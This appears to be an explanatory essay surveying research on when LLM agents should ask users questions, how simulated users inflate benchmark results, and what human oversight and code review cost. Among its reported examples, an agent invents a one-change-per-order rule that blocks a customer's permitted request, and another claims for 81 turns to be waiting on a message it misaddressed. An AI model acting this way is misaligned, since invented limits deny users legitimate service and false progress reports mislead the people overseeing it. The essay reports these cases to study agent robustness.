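*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* includes a small programming task in which a missing detail leads to a question and then to a different result. The paper's method, TIPER, automatically searches for user behaviors that make an agent fail even though the task remains solvable.

The user wants a function that takes a temperature and a wind speed and describes the weather in words such as "breezy" or "cold". The request leaves out the units and the thresholds, so the agent asks about both. The standard simulated user doesn't know the units but lists exact rules, for example "cold and gentle" for a temperature under 15 and a wind speed under 5. The user's message breaks off, so the agent asks for the rest. The user supplies it, and the function passes the tests.

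The second user is cooperative but in a hurry. They answer only the first part of the agent's question, saying that they don't know the units and just want a simple phrase. The agent doesn't ask about the thresholds again. It assumes Fahrenheit and miles per hour, makes up its own thresholds and writes the function.

| Temperature and wind speed | After the follow-up question | After the agent's guesses |
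|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | cold and gentle | freezing with a light breeze |
| 20 and 12 | hot and muggy | freezing and breezy |

The first row comes from the tests, and the second follows from the two versions of the code. If the temperatures are in Celsius, as a threshold of 15 suggests, the second version labels a mild day as freezing.

Both agents asked a sensible opening question, but only one noticed that the answer was incomplete. The other stated its assumption about the units in a comment in the finished code, after the conversation had ended. Splitting the question would probably have helped too, because the hurried user was willing to answer one thing at a time.

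### When the user lets a wrong inference stand

TIPER's list of user behaviours includes "uncorrected assumptions", in which the user lets an agent's wrong inference or half-finished work pass without comment, but doesn't lie or change the goal.

In one of the study's retail conversations, the user appears to consent to such an inference. The customer wants to change the delivery address and the laptop model on one order. The agent wrongly concludes that the shop's policy allows only one change per order and asks the customer to choose. The customer, who has no reason to doubt this, picks the address, and the laptop stays as it was. With the standard simulated user, the same model made both changes under the same policy.

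Here the agent asked the customer which change mattered more, when it should have checked the policy, the only source that could show whether the customer had to choose. When a question rests on a false premise, neither a reply nor silence confirms that premise.

The researchers compared 139 pairs of conversations in which an agent succeeded with the standard user but failed with a user that TIPER had found. Uncorrected assumptions often occurred in conversations where the agent accepted the user's account of a device or system instead of checking it with an available tool. This association doesn't show that the assumptions caused the failure, and several other behaviours led to the same failure.

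Across 12 settings, GPT-5.4 scored between 6 and 34 percentage points lower with the users that TIPER found. People who reviewed 150 of the failed conversations judged the user's behaviour fair in 148 and identified a specific mistake by the agent in 143. The failures therefore seem real, but they would not be as frequent in ordinary use, because TIPER selected these users because they caused trouble. The drop also depended on which model played the user. In telephone support tasks, it shrank from 25 points to between 4 and 5 when a different model followed the same script.

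The difficult users were at least as realistic as the standard ones. On an index of resemblance to human users, they scored 73 in airline conversations and 74 in retail, compared with 68 and 72 for the standard users and 91 and 93 for people.

### Why simulated users flatter the results

Simulated users reply at once, so a benchmark can count an agent's questions but not the time a person would need to notice and answer them. If a real user takes ten minutes to respond to each of five questions, and the agent waits each time, the task takes 50 minutes longer.

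The simulated users in these benchmarks also give unusually good answers. In *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, the user is a script with prepared answers. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user has the whole original issue and knows which files need changing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge in that paper that this user may be more cooperative than a real person.

*SWE-Clar* used a separate reviewing agent, running on the same model as the simulated client, to check the client's replies before the coding agent saw them. The reviewer sent back the replies to 561 of the 4,418 questions. About 300 of these replies were wrong before revision, and about 58 were wrong after it. If all the other replies were correct, the review cut the error rate from 6.8% to 1.3%. Over five questions, the chance of getting only correct answers would rise from about 70% to 94%. Real users may be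 tired or misunderstand the question, and they have nobody to correct their replies.

The simulated user also always has an answer to give, because the researchers removed a detail they already knew. A real user may not have decided yet. SpecBench includes some of this difficulty. When an agent asks one of SpecBench's less technical users about automated deployment, the reply might be "I don't think I use any of those things", which uses up a round and settles little.

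The conditions without questions are probably too harsh as well, since a real user who saw the agent going wrong could interrupt. But a real user can also sometimes offer useful information that nobody wrote down, while the simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* has to say it doesn't know. On balance, the measured gains are probably larger than those in ordinary use.

### Asking at the start or when the claim arises

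The best evidence for asking early comes from a second comparison in *SWE-Clar*. Some agents had to finish their questions before coding, while others could alternate between asking and coding. Luna completed 49% of tasks when it had to ask first and 26% when it could keep asking. For Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%. Both models also gave worse answers about the requirements at the end when they could ask throughout.

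Li and colleagues suggest that new answers got mixed up with old assumptions and half-written code, so the agents lost track of which requirements still applied. Another possible reason is that agents ask less at the start when they can always ask later. Either way, the result supports asking a proper round of questions at the start. It doesn't show that later questions do harm after such a round.

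Late information can still be useful. Gulati and colleagues also ran their timing experiment on code-repair tasks, where the success rate was 0.81 when a missing constraint arrived 10% of the way through, 0.68 when it arrived at 90%, and 0.56 when it never arrived. The paper's abstract says that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but these figures contradict that. (For missing inputs in short tool-using tasks, very late information did do worse than none, with a rate of 0.25 compared with 0.33.)

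More fundamentally, questions asked at the start can't test a conclusion the agent hasn't reached yet. Suppose that in the third hour of the customer export, a trial import fails on a customer called Zoë. The agent concludes that the billing system accepts only unaccented letters, and strips the accents from every name. If it had asked at the start which file format the user wanted, the correct answer, "CSV", wouldn't have helped with this problem. Real clients also reveal some requirements later. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the other 31% came up after that.

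An agent can understand a requirement at the start and still implement it incorrectly. In one *SWE-Clar* task, Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error if its historical data was malformed, but the code it wrote converted the malformed data into an empty list and reported no error. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, depending on the model, the agent's explanation was correct but its program failed.

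A sensible order is therefore to read the available files, settle the goal and main constraints before building, and ask again only about new claims that would change what the user gets.

None of these benchmarks tests that combination in a session lasting hours, and *AM-Bench* stops each run after five minutes. A fair test would give two groups of agents the same opening round of questions and let only one group ask more later.

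## What stops cost people, teams and running agents

Simulated users lose no time to an agent's questions, but real people do. A stop can cost time in four ways:

- The person reads what the agent shows them and answers.
- The person gets back into the work that the stop interrupted.
- The agent sits idle until the answer arrives.
- The agent redoes sound work because the person refused something by mistake.

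The scheduled checks that saved 13.54% of task time in the 48-person study caused hardly any interruptions or delayed answers because the participants were already watching the screen. Most people who hand an agent several hours of work won't be watching it that closely.

An agent can wait a long time for an answer that isn't coming. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It addressed the question to Alex but sent it to a different coworker, then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. The coworkers were simulated, but a question sent to an inbox that nobody reads would have the same effect.

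A refusal wastes work when the agent reads too much into it. Suppose the user in the export example refuses a command because it would overwrite last month's file. They only want a different file name, but the agent might abandon the whole export method and start again. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems let users reject a single action without rejecting the approach behind it.

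### Getting back into interrupted work

The best-known studies of interrupted work predate today's AI agents. They measured different things, and none looked at people supervising agents.

Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmers usually had to work out where they were before they resumed editing. They started editing code within a minute of coming back in only about 10% of the sessions, and without first looking at other parts of the code in only 7%.

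Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people for two weeks. When an e-mail or message alert drew people away from a task, they spent an average of nearly 10 minutes on the diversion. They then took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on the original task.

In *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, González and Harris observed 24 office workers. When the workers resumed interrupted work the same day, they returned to it after about 25 minutes on average. They usually worked on at least two other things in between, so not all of that time was lost.

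In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people answer e-mails, with or without interruptions. Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, interrupted people finished the task faster, and the quality was no worse. But they reported more stress, frustration and time pressure, which a time log would not show.

A person may need only a minute to recover from a question such as "Which of these two folders?" A premise audit takes more thought, so it is probably closer to the interruptions that Iqbal and Horvitz recorded.

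### An eight-hour run with six stops

All inputs to the following example budget are assumptions. An agent has eight hours of work to do and stops for a person after each of the first six hours. At each stop, the person takes 5 minutes to read and answer, then 10 minutes to get back into other work. During the working day, the person notices each stop after 4 minutes, so the agent waits 9 minutes each time. One of the six answers is a mistaken refusal, which makes the agent redo 20 minutes of sound work.

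In the first version, the run starts at 9:00 with the person present. In the second, it starts at 18:00, just as the person leaves, and nobody sees the first question until 9:00 the next morning.

| | Person present | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering | 30 min | 30 min |
| Getting back into other work | 60 min | 50 min |
| Person's total time | 90 min | 80 min |
| Agent waiting for answers | 54 min | 14 h 50 min |
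| Agent redoing sound work | 20 min | 20 min |
| Work finished at | 18:14 | 17:10 the next day |

The overnight run takes slightly less of the person's time, because the first question is waiting when they arrive and doesn't interrupt anything. But the agent does only one hour of work before morning. Without stops, it would have finished at 2:00, and the person could have read the result at 9:00.

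When the person is present, the largest and least certain part of their total time is getting back into other work after each stop. The total falls from 90 minutes to 36 if this takes 1 minute per stop, and rises to 120 if it takes 15.

The overnight agent could also write down its questions, continue with its best guesses and let the person answer all six in the morning. In the worst case, a wrong guess at the first stop spoils everything after it, and at 9:00 the agent has seven hours of work to redo, as much as it would have had left if it had waited. If the guesses were right, or only the later ones were wrong, the person gets the result much sooner.

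This argument holds only if the agent can undo everything it did overnight, and if somebody restores a clean copy instead of telling the agent to patch a result built on a bad guess. The agent also uses more computing time, and the person sees a finished product, which may make them less likely to question the guesses behind it.

One person supervising four such runs would handle 24 stops in a day. At 15 minutes each, the stops would take six hours.

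### How often deployed agents stop

Many organisations make their agents stop much more often than once an hour. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and focused on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on this point, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

At 30 seconds per step, an eight-hour run has 960 steps, so a stop every ten steps would mean 96 stops. If each answer took one minute, the person would spend 96 minutes answering and would have at most five minutes between stops to do anything else.

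The surveyed systems avoid this problem mostly by doing smaller jobs. Of the 20 teams the researchers also interviewed, 16 had agents that followed a workflow designed in advance. One agent helped clinicians get insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing the medical need and identifying risks, always in that order. A person checking such an agent knows what to expect at each point.

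Short waits were also acceptable to most users. About two thirds of the systems with response-time data could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could run in the background. Some processed requests in overnight batches. A wait of a few minutes matters little in such a system, but a question at midnight could hold up the whole batch.

The survey was conducted in 2025 and drew its respondents largely from the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages may not describe agents in general or those in use now. It reports how often the systems stopped but doesn't test whether the stops made them more reliable. Teams said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and users needed answers in time. These reasons are sensible but don't show that ten steps is a better limit than thirty.

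### Work that doesn't appear in the budget

A time budget that counts only from when the agent stops leaves out much of the work of supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

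Only some of the work of supervising an agent happens at a stop. A developer may spend half an hour writing rules that prevent ten later questions. Counting only the questions would understate the time spent on supervision, and the half hour could easily be recorded as setup. Watching is even harder to count, because a developer can glance at the agent every few minutes without the agent ever stopping.

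Developers also looked for ways to spend less effort. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same shortcut that let hidden defects through in the Python experiment. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This is reasonable when time is short, but it can leave the most damaging errors in place.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 had chosen to use agents regularly. They may not be typical, though the researchers expect less experienced people to find supervision harder.

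*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, what could go wrong and how much time they had.

The 5 minutes in the eight-hour budget isn't fixed. On a busy day, the same person might answer in 30 seconds, and the stop would look much shorter in a time log. But they would save that time by reading less, which could also lower the catch rate.

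### When a whole company has too much to review

Agents that need fewer stops can create more work for reviewers later. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests from auto-mode users in companies, but that figure doesn't include the time colleagues spent reading those changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company that aimed to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The chief technology officer set this target in June 2025, and the company gave developers AI coding tools without usage limits. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

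The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The researchers could not attribute the whole increase to AI because developers chose when and how much to use it, but someone still had to deal with all the extra pull requests.

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times as many |
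| Share with any human review | From 89% to 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | From about 39% to 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | From about 19% to 84% |

As the number of pull requests grew, the median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give. An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading, but it seems unlikely that people read twice as much just as carefully.

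The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32%. If that rise happened over the same period as the growth in volume, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without it by the end.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by noticeably more bug fixes than new features. This is some evidence that automated review made up for the lost human review, or that much of the human review had caught little. But He and colleagues note that their measures miss production incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would also miss a feature that works well but isn't what the customer wanted, unless someone reversed it.

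The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so its reviewers probably faced a larger increase than most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of open-source AI projects, found a less dramatic difference. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received human review throughout the period studied. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

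Each review may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. More rounds could mean that reviewers found more problems, that the changes were larger, or that the agent needed several attempts to fix the same problem.

### Sending fewer results to a person

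When reviewers can read only some of an agent's work, it matters which part they read. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much review an agent needs if a person sees only the answers the agent is least confident in.

They used 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent searched the record, gave its verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers above a certain confidence went through without review, and the rest would have gone to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

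$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that go through without review, $a$ is the share of those that are correct, and $h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each agent on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own but needed different amounts of review to meet a 76% reliability target.

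| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Correct among answers without review (calculated) | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest $h$ that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right than GPT-5.4's, so fewer of its wrong answers went through without review. In 1,000 cases, a clinician would review 296 answers from Sonnet 5 and 392 from GPT-5.4. If each review took five minutes, the difference would be eight hours of work.

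Choosing cases by confidence also takes much less review than choosing them at random. If each agent was as accurate on the second half as on the first, random review would have to cover about 75% of Sonnet 5's cases and 58% of GPT-5.4's to reach the reliability in the table.

The researchers compared two agents under the same kind of rule, so the results don't show that one way of scheduling human checks beats another. No clinicians reviewed the answers. The researchers instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct. If the true figure were 75%, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target with its threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not.

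Both agents also overshot the 76% target. The researchers deliberately aimed higher so that the result would hold up statistically, and there are few thresholds to choose from when an agent uses only a few confidence values. For example, MiniMax-M3 needed a 33.9% review rate and Qwen-3.7-Plus needed 61.9%, although they were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence estimates were better. Qwen's nearest usable threshold made it more reliable than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore warn against comparing agents at a single target.

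Reviewers checked the agent's work after it had finished, so the agent never had to wait. That works for a short question about a patient's record, but in a long session reviewers would catch an early mistake too late.

### What happens without a person

Leaving people out also has a downside, because some tasks succeed only after someone helps. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

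According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours had at least one human intervention. The agent may have taken much more or less time than a person would.

Without a narrower definition, "at least one intervention" could mean that a researcher supplied a missing password, changed their mind about an experiment or redirected an agent that had spent an hour on the wrong problem. Only the last of these would be a caught error. The figure also doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help, or how many failed despite it.

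Even so, a few successful interventions can justify having someone available. Suppose an intervention takes 15 minutes of a person's time, including getting back into other work, and a successful task saves them four hours. The intervention saves time on average if it raises the chance of success by more than about 6 percentage points. For a task that saves eight hours, the threshold is about 3 points.

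A financial software company defines interventions more specifically, apparently from work with its own product. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) counts one whenever a person has to steer, correct or guide the workflow. Requests needed an average of 2.9 interventions and a median of 2. Some requests raised the average by needing far more help than others, so planning for two stops per request would leave too little time for the difficult ones.

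More rounds of work did not always mean more interventions. Requests in one of the company's two codebases took an average of 9.4 rounds and 2.6 interventions, while requests in the other took 6.7 rounds and 3 interventions. The paper suggests that the system can sometimes resolve repeated problems that would otherwise need a person. A long run may therefore need less human time than a short one, and stopping every few rounds could interrupt people while the agent is making progress without them.
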